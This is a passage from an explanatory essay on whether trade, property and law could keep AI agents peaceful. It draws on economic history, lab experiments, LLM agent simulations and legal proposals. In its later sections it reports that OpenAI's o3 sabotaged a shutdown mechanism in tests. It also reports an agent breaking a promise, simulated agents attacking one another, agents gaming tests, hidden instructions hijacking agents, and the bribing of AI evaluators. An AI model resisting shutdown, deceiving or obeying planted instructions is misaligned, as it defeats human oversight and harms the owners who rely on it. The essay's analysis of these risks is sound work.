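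In Greif's model, merchants join the boycott out of self-interest, because a known cheat must be paid more to stay honest. Suppose an agent can steal $100 at any time but would then never work again. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a steady job is worth ten times its yearly wage, so a wage of $10 is enough to keep him honest. Now suppose that half of all jobs end each year for reasons unrelated to cheating. An agent with a good name finds another job immediately, so $10 is still enough. A known cheat does not, so his job is worth only about 1.8 times the wage. An employer would have to pay him about $55 to keep him honest, and would therefore rather hire somebody else.

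The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed this account in 2012. They argued that the letters contain little evidence of boycotts by the whole group, and that the Maghribis used courts and formal contracts and did business with outsiders. In their view, reputation supplemented the law. Greif replied that they had misread important documents and that courts were of limited use against a dishonest agent overseas. Both sides accept that reputation mattered, but the case is weak evidence that traders can do without courts. Even on Greif's account, the system needed a fairly small group whose members knew one another and wrote often. A thousand traders form 499,500 pairs, far too many for everyone to follow by letter.

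In 1990 Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast showed how a single judge could solve this problem without the power to use force. Their model was inspired by the law merchant, the commercial law that medieval traders used at fairs. In the model, traders never meet the same partner twice. Before a deal, a trader can pay the judge to check whether the partner has an unpaid judgment against him. Only a trader who has made this check can sue if the partner cheats. The judge keeps a record of traders who refuse to pay judgments, and other traders avoid them.

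Suppose an honest deal brings each side $10, while cheating brings the cheat $25 and loses his victim $15. A check costs $1, a lawsuit costs $2, and the judge awards damages of $20. The victim will sue, because he spends $2 to get $20. A cheat who pays the damages keeps only $5, less than the $10 from an honest deal. If he refuses to pay, he saves $20 but loses all his future deals, which are worth $81 after the cost of checks, using the same discount factor. So traders deal honestly, and the judge has no cases to hear. Traders keep paying for checks because one who skipped a check could not sue, so his partner would gain by cheating him.

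This system works among strangers, and each trader needs to know only one fact about a partner. AI agents could check a shared register in a fraction of a second. But the model assumes that traders keep their names, and AI agents may be able to change theirs. In the example, a $20 fee for each new name would stop a cheat from starting again with a clean record, because cheating brings only $15 more than an honest deal. The model also offers no protection from a trader who plans to leave the market for good. Milgrom, North and Weingast recognised that the judge might also be dishonest and demand bribes to keep a record clean, but they showed that the prospect of future fees could keep him honest.

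Edwards and Ogilvie point out that at the best-known medieval fairs, in the French region of Champagne, the counts provided courts and officials who could enforce contracts, so the fairs did not rely on judges without power. The model shows that record-keeping can support trade among strangers, but the Champagne fairs do not show that it did so alone.

Towns had another method that required even less information, because a court had to know only which town a merchant came from. If he failed to pay a debt in another town, the creditor's court could seize goods from any merchant from the debtor's town. That gave the debtor's neighbours a reason to make him pay. Greif thinks the system declined in the late thirteenth century partly because merchants could lie about their origins more easily as towns and trade grew. A similar rule could make an AI developer's other customers pay for a theft by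 one copy of its model. The rule would fail in the same way if agents could hide which model they ran on.

### Trading with bandits

A boycott does little to protect people from a stronger party that can rob them and leave. The economist Peter Leeson studied such a case in late nineteenth-century west-central Africa, where armed caravans from the coast travelled inland for ivory, rubber and wax. The caravans could take these goods by force if the villagers had any in stock.

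Leeson found that the villagers protected themselves by keeping little in stock and asking for payment in advance. A caravan that found almost nothing worth stealing could attack for a small gain, or hand over cloth and come back later for the rubber. Once it had paid, it needed the villagers alive and able to work, so it had a reason to protect them from other raiders. Neither side needed a judge or news about the other's reputation, so the method could work between strangers. It depended on whether the villagers were worth more as producers than as captives, in a region where traders also sold slaves.

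The villagers were safer because they owed a debt to the stronger side. In the Russian Empire, the weaker group had lent money to members of the stronger one, and the debt became a reason for violence. People who lived on rents or dividends from much more capable AIs would be in the lenders' position. An AI that had paid a person in advance would have a reason to keep that person safe, but only while the person still owed it useful work.

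Leeson's method would also do little for an AI agent that a thief could copy and put to work.

### Companies with armies

In the cases so far, trade or the promise of it gave people some reason to hold back from fighting. The English and Dutch East India Companies, founded in 1600 and 1602, were among the most successful traders of their time, but they also fought wars. Each had a government charter that gave it a national monopoly on trade with Asia. The Dutch charter also let the company build forts, hire soldiers, sign treaties and wage war, and the English company received similar powers later in the 1600s. In 1614 Jan Pieterszoon Coen, who later ran the Dutch company's operations in Asia, told its directors that they could not have trade without war or war without trade.

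Coen put this into practice in the Banda Islands, in present-day Indonesia, then the world's only source of nutmeg. The company had pressed local leaders to sign contracts to sell only to the Dutch, but the islanders kept selling to others who offered better terms. In 1621 Coen invaded. His soldiers killed, enslaved or drove out most of the population, which historians usually put at about 15,000. The company then divided the nutmeg groves into plantations and brought in slaves to work them. The Bandanese failed Jha's test because the nutmeg that the Dutch wanted so badly grew on trees that an invader could seize and other people could tend.

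The war was worth its cost because it gave the company a monopoly. Once it controlled all the nutmeg, the company could limit the supply and charge European buyers far more than it paid to produce it. It never gained the same control over pepper, which grew in too many places. A firm that captures a small part of a competitive market cannot raise the price, so the captured goods alone have to cover the cost of fighting. The danger is greater where one attack can capture a hub like those that give governments power over a whole network.

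At home in Amsterdam and London, both companies raised money from shareholders, honoured contracts and took their disputes to court. In Asia, no court had authority over both of them. They had agreed in 1619 to share the spice trade, but in 1623 Dutch officials on the island of Ambon tortured and beheaded ten of the English company's men, whom they accused of plotting to seize the fort. The English company received compensation only in 1654, after England had won a naval war against the Dutch. The two firms had much the same owners and goals in Europe as in Asia, so they probably fought in Asia mainly because they had no common jurisdiction there.

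The English company's record in India supports this explanation. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, and lost. It had to ask the emperor for pardon and pay a fine before it could resume trading. The company's chances improved after 1707, when the empire began to break up. In 1757 its forces defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, with help from some of his own commanders and from Bengal's leading bankers, who wanted to replace him. The company was a chartered trader throughout this period, but by 1757 no power in India was strong enough to punish it.

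Other people bore much of the cost. In 1765 the company gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it used the money to pay soldiers and buy Bengali cloth for export, much as Germany later bought French goods with French money. A famine killed a large part of Bengal's population around 1770, but the company kept collecting taxes. Its employees often gained more from war than its shareholders did. Robert Clive, who commanded at Plassey, became one of the richest men in Britain. The company nearly went bankrupt in 1772 and needed a government loan of £1.4 million. When the Dutch company failed in the 1790s, the Dutch state took over its debts.

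Distance made it harder for the owners to control any of this. A letter from London took about six months to reach Bengal, so employees could start and finish a war before the directors heard about it. AI agents would report to their owners much faster, but they could also do far more between reports. An owner may also not want to know about a raid in advance if it can keep the profits and leave the damages to an insolvent subsidiary.

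The companies were always larger actors than an agent with a thousandth of a market, but the English company was weak in India for its first century and a half. It grew by using the revenue from each conquest to pay for the next, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men. A group of AI agents that captured data centres could likewise use the computing power from each seizure to help with the next, so a court or coalition strong enough to stop the first might be too weak to stop a later one.

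## Experiments on exchange and theft with people and with AI agents

In a laboratory, researchers can set up a small economy without a court, watch what people do, and run it again with one rule changed. Nobody can rerun the history of the East India companies this way, with a court added.

### Goods that anyone can take

In 2009 the economists Crockett, Smith and Wilson published an experiment on how people discover trade. Players in a computer game made red and blue goods and earned money by consuming them. They had to discover for themselves that they could send goods to one another, and then that each would do better by specialising. Players who specialised and traded could triple their earnings. The software made theft impossible.

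Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, removed that protection. Eight people played in each session, and any of them could take another player's goods at no cost. They could talk in a chat room. The instructions did not call anything property or theft, but the players began using those words themselves once others started taking their goods.

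Only one or two of about a dozen groups agreed on what belonged to whom. Players in those groups organised themselves and saw what they could gain from trade. They persuaded one another that everyone would be better off if nobody stole, and then kept their promises. Theft in this game destroyed no goods, but it prevented trade, and a group that never traded gave up two-thirds of what it could have earned.

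Kimbrough and colleagues also gave some groups ways to protect their goods privately, but this made outcomes worse on average. One danger is that players who shut out thieves also shut out their trading partners. AI agents would face a similar choice, because an agent that ignores every message from strangers is hard to trick but can't sell them anything.

People did much better in a later set of sessions. According to *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, players in five of six sessions developed a convention of "mutual taking", in which each let the other take goods, so that taking became a way to trade. The study also used simple software agents that returned favours and kept adjusting towards whatever earned more. These agents behaved much like people when property was secure, but not when theft was possible, because they didn't invent mutual taking. Once they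 had the convention as an option, they adopted it and behaved like people again. Today's language models are far more capable, but an economy of agents could still easily contain many that can follow a convention and few that can invent one.

Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, in *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, set up three villages that needed a good available only from abroad. Groups that had earlier played without enforced property rights found it harder to specialise and to build the relationships that long-distance trade required. If AI agents respond similarly, it would be better to protect their property before they start trading than to wait until theft becomes a problem.

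Wilson (2015), in *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property*, argues that a rule of property grows out of what people already regard as right. In his view, people do weigh costs and benefits, but against a background of customs that they could never fully write down. If so, the participants in these experiments were strangers trying to apply the habits of ordinary life to an odd new game, and mostly failing, so the results don't show property arising from nothing. In place of those habits, AI agents other than emulations would have only what they had learned from human writing and later training.

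### What it costs to deter thieves

Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, ran an experiment in which players could neither trade nor talk. In each of 30 rounds, ten students chose to be producers or predators, which the instructions called only Type B and Type A. Producers split their time between making goods and defending them, and predators spent all their time taking producers' goods.

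In three sessions, all ten students chose at the same time. In three others, an eleventh student acted as a government and began each round by announcing how much time every producer had to spend on defence. This student earned the same as a producer and so had no reason to exploit the producers. In all, 63 students took part. The averages for the last ten rounds imply that the ten players used their time roughly as follows.

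| Use of time | No government | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing | 75% | 6% |
| Defence | 14% | 74% |
| Producing | 11% | 20% |

Output depends only on the time spent producing, so groups without a government produced about 89 per cent less than they could have. A government almost ended theft and raised output by about three-quarters, but groups still produced 80 per cent less than they could have, nearly all because of defence.

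Peace required this much defence because theft was so effective. Let D be the time that producers spend on defence divided by the time they spend producing, and let θ measure how effective theft is. In the model behind the game, a producer earns D/θ times as much as a predator, so producing is more profitable than theft once D is greater than θ. Duffy and Kim set θ at 3.4 because they wanted theft to be common. If producers spend 80 per cent of their time on defence, D is 4, which deters theft. At 70 per cent, D is only 2.3. If θ were 0.25, a little over 20 per cent would be enough. For AI agents, θ would reflect the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security.

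Each of the three student governors discovered the 80 per cent rule, on average by about the tenth round. All three later tried 70 per cent, hoping to reduce defence gradually to nothing while people went on producing. If that had worked, each player would have earned $6 a round instead of $1.20. But in a group with no defences, a single predator could have taken $54 from the other nine. Each time a governor tried 70 per cent, between four and eight of the ten players turned to theft. An owner of AI agents who had seen no thefts for a year might make the same mistake by cutting the security budget.

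The government in this game never caught or punished anyone. It probably helped because players knew how well defended the producers were before they decided whether to steal. Without a government, everyone chose at the same moment, so thieves could not see the defences and be discouraged by them. In the last ten rounds of one session without a government, producers spent an average of only 29 per cent of their time on defence. Twice in that session, everyone chose to steal, so nobody produced anything.

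Agents might get some of the same benefit without a state if an auditor checked and published how secure each one was. But the governors' orders were binding, and Duffy and Kim did not test whether advice would have worked as well.

### Groups and partners

In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012), participants could use their resources to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. Some could also form groups and pool their resources, but this did not make people more cooperative and may have made conflict worse. A group strong enough to protect its members may also be strong enough to rob outsiders, so defensive alliances among AI agents would not necessarily bring peace.

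Lasting partnerships seem more promising. Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, let people give goods, try to take them, or resist at a loss to both sides. Many took at first but over time began giving and receiving in turn, which the instructions had not suggested. Their supplies rose and fell at different times, so each could help when the other was short. Agents whose incomes all fell at the same time would have less reason to maintain such a partnership.

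Peace can be harder to keep in larger groups. In another laboratory experiment, people could pay towards shared protection of property. Members of larger groups each paid about as much as members of smaller ones, but the larger groups fought more and produced less. However, laboratory groups are far smaller than the markets imagined for AI agents.

### A ruler among nine agents

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment of this kind with language models, was inspired by Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who argued that people would escape constant violence by submitting to a sovereign. The experiment normally used nine agents, all running GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than those of 2026. Each agent started with ten units of land and two of food, and ate one unit of food a day. Agents could farm, trade, rob or give. A victim of robbery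 could resist or submit. An agent that submitted permanently became the robber's subordinate and could expect protection in return.

The agents usually fought at first and later came under a single ruler. In one typical run, this happened around day 21. Dai and colleagues compared the agents' behaviour before and after this change across 85 runs.

| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
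|---|---|---|
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Attempted robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Accepted trades | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The rules made a single ruler hard to avoid. Each submission reduced the number of independent agents by one, and a subordinate could not become independent again, so eight submissions among nine agents always left one ruler. Subordinates could not refuse when a superior robbed them, so part of the fall in resisted robberies came directly from the rules. The fall in attempted robberies is more informative, because agents could still try to rob. But the prompts changed slightly with an agent's rank, which may have affected its choices.

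Agents made more offers under a ruler, but their partners accepted about 30 per cent of them, compared with 33 per cent before, so trade grew less than it first appears from the table.

Hunger doesn't explain the early robberies. A day's farming on ten units of land yielded an average of five units of food, enough to feed an agent for five days. In the prompts, Dai and colleagues told agents to put their own interests first and to want social status, which an agent could raise by winning a fight. They also described a desire for peace and stability, so they had suggested both the fighting and the wish to end it.

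The outcome also depended on a technical setting that limits a model to its most likely responses. When the limit was strict, the agents only robbed and resisted. Agents with very short memories also took much longer to accept a ruler, apparently because they forgot how their last fights had gone. Groups of five, nine and fifteen agents behaved similarly, but that range is too narrow for us to infer how an economy of thousands would behave.

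### Agents with no way to steal

Agents had much less direction in the experiments in *AI Agent Economics* (August 2026). The experiments used 24 separate worlds, each with six agents running on either GPT or DeepSeek models for up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus a small amount each time it called its model, and normally dropped out when its energy ran out. It could earn more by solving computer-security puzzles, but only three were available each day. Agents could talk, vote and transfer energy, and they had no instructions to trade or keep promises.

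In a trial world without puzzles, the agents talked and chose leaders but never transferred any energy. In the twelve main worlds, where they could work, they made 86 transfers, worth about 14 per cent of the energy they earned. About a third of these transfers kept an agent running that did not have enough energy for its next daily charge. Two of the twelve worlds had no transfers.

Across the 24 worlds, agents also made 20 loans and 54 political promises of access to puzzles. They kept 15 of those promises and clearly broke two. A promise counted as broken only if the agent won office, could have kept the promise and still did not, so most of the others were never really tested. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for its vote, then won the election and gave the puzzles to others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it."

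GPT and DeepSeek agents behaved differently. In the four baseline worlds, GPT agents made at least 39 of the 41 transfers. When running out of energy no longer had consequences, promises of access to puzzles rose from 9 to 36, and the whole increase came from DeepSeek agents. Each comparison had only two worlds per model, so the pattern might not hold in a larger test. Still, the difference suggests that a forecast about "AI agents" in general could be wrong for many of them.

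In half of the main worlds, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles, while in the other half the computer handed them out at random. Under leaders, there were fewer days without any work assigned, and the longest time any agent went without work was shorter. But leaders gave themselves more of the work, and inequality rose. Duffy and Kim's governors could not favour themselves in this way, because their pay was tied to that of the producers.

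None of these agents could steal, because the software protected every balance, as it had in the trading game of 2009. The results suggest that AI agents will trade and lend without instructions once their property is secure, but we can't tell from them whether agents would respect property they could take. The average agent in the main worlds lasted only 11 of the 25 days, so many would have had a strong motive to rob a neighbour.

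Some agents do attack when they can. *AI Agent Economics* describes other simulations, modelled on the foraging program Sugarscape, in which AI agents shared resources but also attacked one another when resources were scarce. This fits the evidence from Colombia, where violence rose when honest work paid less. It also suggests that the peaceful lending in the six-agent worlds may have depended on the software.

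### Larger societies

Researchers have simulated much larger groups, but not yet in a way that tests the claim about peace. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that no true society of AI agents exists yet. They think such a society would need agents that pursue their own objectives, make their own decisions and live under shared rules. It would also need enough agents, interacting for long enough, to produce effects that nobody could predict from a single agent.

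One simulation they discuss had 10,000 agents and produced political polarisation, but its agents had cooperative goals and its designers fixed the rules. Simulated markets give agents rival goals but are generally small and tightly controlled. So the large simulations leave out much of the conflict, and those with more conflict are too small to show whether peace would last as the number of agents grew.

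Lee and colleagues warn that rules which work for a few agents may fail for many. For example, turn-taking might collapse if thousands of agents flooded the system with messages to get in first. A court or a register of known thieves could fail in the same way if agents overwhelmed it with false complaints.

Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of language models developed shared conventions through repeated dealings, without anyone imposing them. This mildly supports Assadi's argument that AIs would respect property because each expected the others to. But the groups also developed strong collective biases that the individual agents did not show. A group could therefore settle on a rule that protected AIs but not people, even if no agent had favoured it at the start.

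### Human stories and missing stakes

Language models learn from text that almost certainly includes Hobbes and many stories in which a lawless town gets a sheriff. When agents with Hobbesian instructions end up under a ruler, they may be completing a familiar story instead of responding to their situation.

Some of the worlds in *AI Agent Economics* kept the same rules but changed the wording of the prompts. In some, the prompts left out the instruction to survive, and in others they used neutral symbols in place of political terms. Agents made about as many transfers as with the original prompts, and they still competed for the right to hand out work. The wording therefore seems to have mattered little, though a model might recognise an election even if the word isn't used.

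A harder test would make submitting to a ruler, the familiar ending from Hobbes, a bad choice. Suppose robbers took one unit of food a day from each agent, and a ruler would stop them but take three. An agent that responds to its situation would stay independent, while one that was repeating Hobbes might submit anyway. Dai and colleagues did not run a test like this.

If the agents are copying stories, that is a serious problem for using them to study human societies. It matters less for predicting what AI agents will do, because agents in a real market would have learned from much the same text. But training agents to maximise profit could weaken the habits they learned from that text, and a prompt as forceful as the one in *Artificial Leviathan* could also change how they behave. A simulation's predictions are therefore most reliable for agents with the same model, training and instructions.

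The agents also had nothing of their own at stake. Duffy and Kim paid their students real money, an average of $28.60 in sessions without a government and $34.95 in sessions with one, whereas an agent's energy is only a number in a program. The agents in *AI Agent Economics* did respond to whether running out of energy removed them from the world. When it no longer did, transfers fell from 41 to 1, since no agent needed help to keep going. But the agents still held 89 contested elections over the right to hand out work that no longer affected their survival.

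Such agents may compete because the setting looks like a contest, and may steal more readily in a game than they would from a real account. Human players have the same problem to a lesser degree. The students in Duffy and Kim's experiment usually had about a dollar at stake in a round, and predators could not take the $5 each student received for showing up.

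## Law applied to AI agents, and how deployed agents behave

The case that trade, property rights and law would keep the peace among AI agents relies partly on courts to punish an agent that attacks another. A court can do this only if it can identify the wrongdoer, seize something of value, act before the wrongdoer disappears, and impose a penalty that the wrongdoer wants to avoid. An AI agent may lack the fixed identity, possessions and fear of prison that most human thieves have.

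### Finding the defendant

Human legal identity is an invention. *An Economy of AI Agents*, by the economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, traces it to the growth of trade and cities, when people began to deal with strangers. In the fourth century BC, the rulers of Qin in China imposed surnames on their people to tax them. In ancient Athens, only citizens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract, and citizens had to register. Firms today must register before they can sue.

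AI agents are harder to register because they copy themselves, split up and vanish. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate this in *How to Count AIs* with a story set in 2030. A householder asks an AI assistant to speed up the internet connection, and the assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out some cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because something in this group used a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

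Arbel and his co-authors distinguish two tasks for the law. "Thin" identification connects an action to a responsible human. "Thick" identification picks out the agent itself, as a unit with stable goals, so that the penalty falls on whatever made the decision. They illustrate the second task with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is always blamed for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, no penalty will deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them prospers, a court has to punish both. Copies of an AI agent could be like the twins in either case, and nobody can yet tell which by examining the software.

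A register that linked every agent to an owner would accomplish much of the thin task. But owners who might have to pay for their agents' mistakes have a reason to keep those agents hard to trace. The model running an agent can also change while the owner stays the same. In a post reproduced in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, an agent on Moltbook wrote that it had been Claude Opus 4.5 an hour earlier and was now Kimi K2.5, a model from a different company. If the agent had stolen something before the switch, a court could still fine the owner, but it is unclear which program the court should ban.

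### An agent with $100

Suppose an agent with $100 can save $20 on a job by skipping a security check, but skipping it creates a 10 per cent chance of an accident that costs strangers $10,000. The expected damage is $1,000, so an agent that had to pay for all of it would do the check. This agent can lose only its $100, so skipping the check costs it $10 on average and saves it $20. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Raising the damages to $1 million would make no difference, because the agent could still pay only $100.

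The agent may not lose even its money, because it could send it to a copy of itself on another machine before a court acts. If its owner then deletes the original, the victims have nobody to sue and nothing to collect, unless the law lets them pursue the copy.

*Beyond Named Mechanisms*, by Nikolos Gurney and Fred Morstatter, describes three ways an economy could treat a copy of an AI agent. The copy could be a new supplier, which owes nothing for what the original did. It could be extra capacity that the original's owner licenses out. The owner then collects the payment, while the duty to do the job falls on a temporary program that has no account and later disappears. Or the copy could be a successor, which inherits the original's commitments but not its money, and shares duties with all the other copies.

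Gurney and Morstatter consider duties to perform a task, but a legislature could apply the same rules to damages. Victims would then collect nothing under the licensing rule, because the debtor would never have any money. Under the successor rule, a hundred copies with $100 each could together pay the whole $10,000. They would also have a reason to watch one another, as merchants did when a foreign court could seize their goods for a neighbour's debt.

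In a small simulation, Gurney and Morstatter ran the three arrangements on the same 64 delivery-style planning tasks, with sixteen original agents and sixteen copies. The agents took the same technical steps under each arrangement, and only the rights and payments differed. A court therefore couldn't work out who owed what by studying the software, so lawmakers would have to choose a rule. Every task succeeded, so the simulation doesn't show which rule works best when something goes wrong.

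### Owners, bonds and insurance

An owner usually has more to lose than the agent. Suppose the owner in the example has $50,000 and could spend $300 on monitoring that cuts the chance of an accident from 10 per cent to 2. Expected damages would fall from $1,000 to $200, so an owner who would have to pay them should buy the monitoring. But if victims could win against the owner only one time in four, the monitoring would save the owner $200 on average, which is less than its $300 price, so the owner would do better without it.

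Victims who sue an AI agent's owner might well lose often. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people responsible for harm they could not foresee or prevent. Someone who employs a human agent is also generally liable only for acts within that agent's authority, and it is hard to say which acts are within the authority of an AI agent told to make $1 million. The owner may also live abroad, or may be a company with $100 in the bank.

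Even a rich and careful owner cannot check everything. Arbel and colleagues imagine a legal system in which Wal-Mart is liable when an employee commits murder, but the employee is not. The company might have screened its staff better, but the employee knew the plan and could have prevented the crime simply by not committing it. They want the law to be able to penalise an AI agent for the same reason.

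Bonds and insurance can both ensure that money is available. A bond is money that somebody deposits before the agent starts work and loses if the agent does harm. In the example, a bond of a little over $200 would be enough to deter skipping the check, because a 10 per cent chance of losing it would cost the depositor more, on average, than the $20 saved. The victims of an accident would still be nearly $9,800 short. A bond of $10,000 would cover them, but at 5 per cent interest it would cost $500 a year, which a small agent might not earn.

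Insurance compensates victims more cheaply by spreading the risk among many owners. It encourages care only if careful owners pay lower premiums. An insurer that could verify monitoring might charge $200 for a monitored agent and $1,000 for an unmonitored one, before adding its own costs. If the law made insurance compulsory, even an owner too poor to pay damages would then save $800 in premiums by spending $300 on monitoring.

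The insurer risks a much larger loss if the agents are copies. With a thousand monitored agents, it would collect $200,000 in premiums and expect twenty accidents costing $200,000 in total. But if all the agents share one flaw, there might instead be a 2 per cent chance that they all fail at once, which would cost $10 million. Hadfield and Koh warn about such correlated mistakes. Automated trading probably worsened the Flash Crash of 2010, when shares lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes.

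### Courts and automatic escrow

An agent could make thousands of deals before a court held its first hearing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents deal with one another, recommends naming arbitrators and cancellation periods in advance. A victim could then contest or reverse a bad deal, though only at human speed. Cancellation periods would also slow trade. If each deal allowed a day for cancellation, a chain of ten deals, each dependent on the last, would take ten days.

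Xu proposes escrow run by software as a substitute for courts, because nobody can sue an agent or make it testify. The buyer pays into a program on a public ledger, and the program releases the money when the seller supplies proof that the work is done. This works for a computation whose result a program can verify, but not for legal advice or a translation, where somebody has to judge the quality.

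Some escrow systems give that job to another AI agent, called the evaluator. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, warns that a seller could bribe the evaluator or secretly run it. If a sale is worth $1,000 and the evaluator earns $5 for an honest opinion, a dishonest seller can afford to offer more. Medieval merchants faced the same danger from corrupt judges.

A more basic limit of escrow is that it protects only parties who have agreed to deal with each other. A thief has made no agreement with the victim, and so has deposited no money that could be forfeited. Software could therefore replace courts in much of ordinary trade and still leave attacks unpunished.

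### Penalties that an agent would mind

A court could order someone to switch off an agent, ban it from certain work, take its assets, retrain it or delete it. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives three reasons to doubt that such penalties would work. Developers and users may not want to build in penalties that could lose them business. People may be unable to switch off an agent much more capable than they are. And an agent's motives may differ so much from those of people and companies that penalties do not deter it.

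Deletion may mean little to an agent whose copies go on pursuing its goals. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that had already resisted shutdown resisted more when the instructions added that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models care about their copies. But the added sentence also drew attention to survival, and that alone may have changed the behaviour.

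Fines should work on a wider range of agents. Almost any long-term goal requires money and computing power, so an agent with such a goal has a reason to avoid losing them. But a fine that arrives after the task is done will not deter an agent that wants only to finish that task.

Kolt considers a different approach, based on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart thought that in a healthy legal system, people treat the law as a standard for their own conduct and don't just calculate what they can get away with. An agent built to do the same would obey even when nobody was watching. It might also respect a law's purpose, whereas an agent told to make the maximum legal profit would search for loopholes. Kolt says this would be hard to achieve, partly because AI agents tend to find ways of scoring well on a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. This approach would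 also make peace depend on the agents' values again, a dependence Hanson hoped law would remove.

### Should an agent be a legal person?

Arbel and colleagues propose giving AI agents a legal identity through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. AIs would run the A-corp, and humans named on a public register would own it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Each of its official acts would need a secure digital certificate, so a court would not have to work out which of an AI's many copies had signed a contract.

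They expect A-corps to solve the problem of thick identity on their own. The AIs in charge would need the company's money and computing power for their own goals, so they would share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. The survivors would behave like single agents with consistent goals, and a fine would give each one a reason to be careful.

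Suppose the agent in the earlier example becomes an A-corp that still has only $100 in cash but expects to earn $5,000 from its customers. A $10,000 judgment would now cost it the whole business, so skipping the check would cost $510 on average instead of $10. This threat deters the A-corp only if its managers can't quietly move the customers and software to a new one. The human owners could also presumably withdraw the profits, and an AI manager that expected to lose everything to them would have little reason to protect the business.

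The main objection is that personhood would let people avoid blame. Pope Leo XIV argued in October 2026 that giving AI systems legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. An owner could withdraw an A-corp's profits every month, leave $100 in its account, and tell its victims to sue it. Owners can already do much the same with subsidiaries, but a company that needs no staff would make this cheaper.

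The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for a ban on businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mostly for crime. Such businesses could also move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could demand registration in return for access to their markets and to computing power.

The Pope's objection is strong if an A-corp is liable instead of its owner, but much weaker if victims can sue both, as they can with Wal-Mart and its employee. Arbel and colleagues would keep owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. This rule would not cover unforeseeable harm by an A-corp with no money, so A-corps would still need compulsory insurance.

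Legislators have so far mostly kept responsibility with people and companies. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that some robots might become "electronic persons", but the European Union did not adopt the idea. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against AI personhood. A California law that took effect in 2026 bars companies from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. European rules for products sold after 9 December 2026 make software companies liable for certain kinds of damage from defects, even if nobody was negligent.

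As Kolt notes, recent safety laws in California and New York mention conduct by AI models that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. But those laws impose the resulting duties on the models' developers.

### Law that agents write

The case for peace assumes agents will work under law inherited from people. Kolt expects agents to also use, write and enforce the law. In 2023 a city government in Brazil used AI to draft legislation, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated it plans to do so nationally. Agents have no standing in court, but websites already let them hire people to act for them.

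An agent that helped write financial rules could make them lenient towards agents, even without a conspiracy. Most agents will probably run on a few leading models, so the agent that drafts a rule and the agent that interprets it may share the same biases. Agents could also change rules faster than people could read them. Human owners might then lose income through a series of lawful amendments, much as they would under the land tax described earlier.

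### Agents that trade for people

Agents can already bargain for their owners. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic set up a market for 69 of its employees. Its model Claude first asked each person what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents with a budget of $100 each then haggled for a week, and no human approved the deals. They made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods. People rated the typical deal at about 4 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

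Some of the mistakes were harmless. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, and another made up a story about moving into a new home. The company also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model without knowing it. On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair.

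The owners of weaker agents in this market lost money to the owners of stronger ones, even though nobody broke a rule. Property law doesn't protect people from bad bargains, so if the gap between agents grew, people could lose much of what they own in a completely peaceful economy.

The market was a poor test of theft because the agents could not keep the goods and worked for colleagues, who handled delivery themselves. One agent bought nineteen ping-pong balls for itself, with its owner's permission. Anthropic keeps them in its office on Claude's behalf, though Claude does not legally own them.

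Strangers would have more reason to cheat. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) uses a simulated market, in which customers' agents deal with restaurants' agents, to test how well different models resist persuasion, fake credentials and hidden instructions that take control of the agent reading them. An agent that falls for hidden instructions may send its owner's money to a thief in what looks to the bank like an ordinary payment, and the owner would have to prove that someone had taken control of the agent.

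### Proposals on Moltbook

Agents have also discussed how to deal with cheats. The escrow scheme on Moltbook mentioned earlier included independent arbitrators to settle disputes and spending limits to stop a trick from emptying an agent's account. The arbitrators would have to put up collateral, which is a sensible safeguard against bribery if somebody can prove that they took a bribe. The post also said that economic actors "need property rights".

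In another post, an agent reported that a scan of 286 add-on programs for agents had found one that stole passwords while posing as a weather tool. The agent suggested that authors sign their programs, that each program carry a record of who had checked and vouched for it, and that agents audit programs together. Like the Maghribi traders' letters, this system would rely on shared information about who could be trusted.

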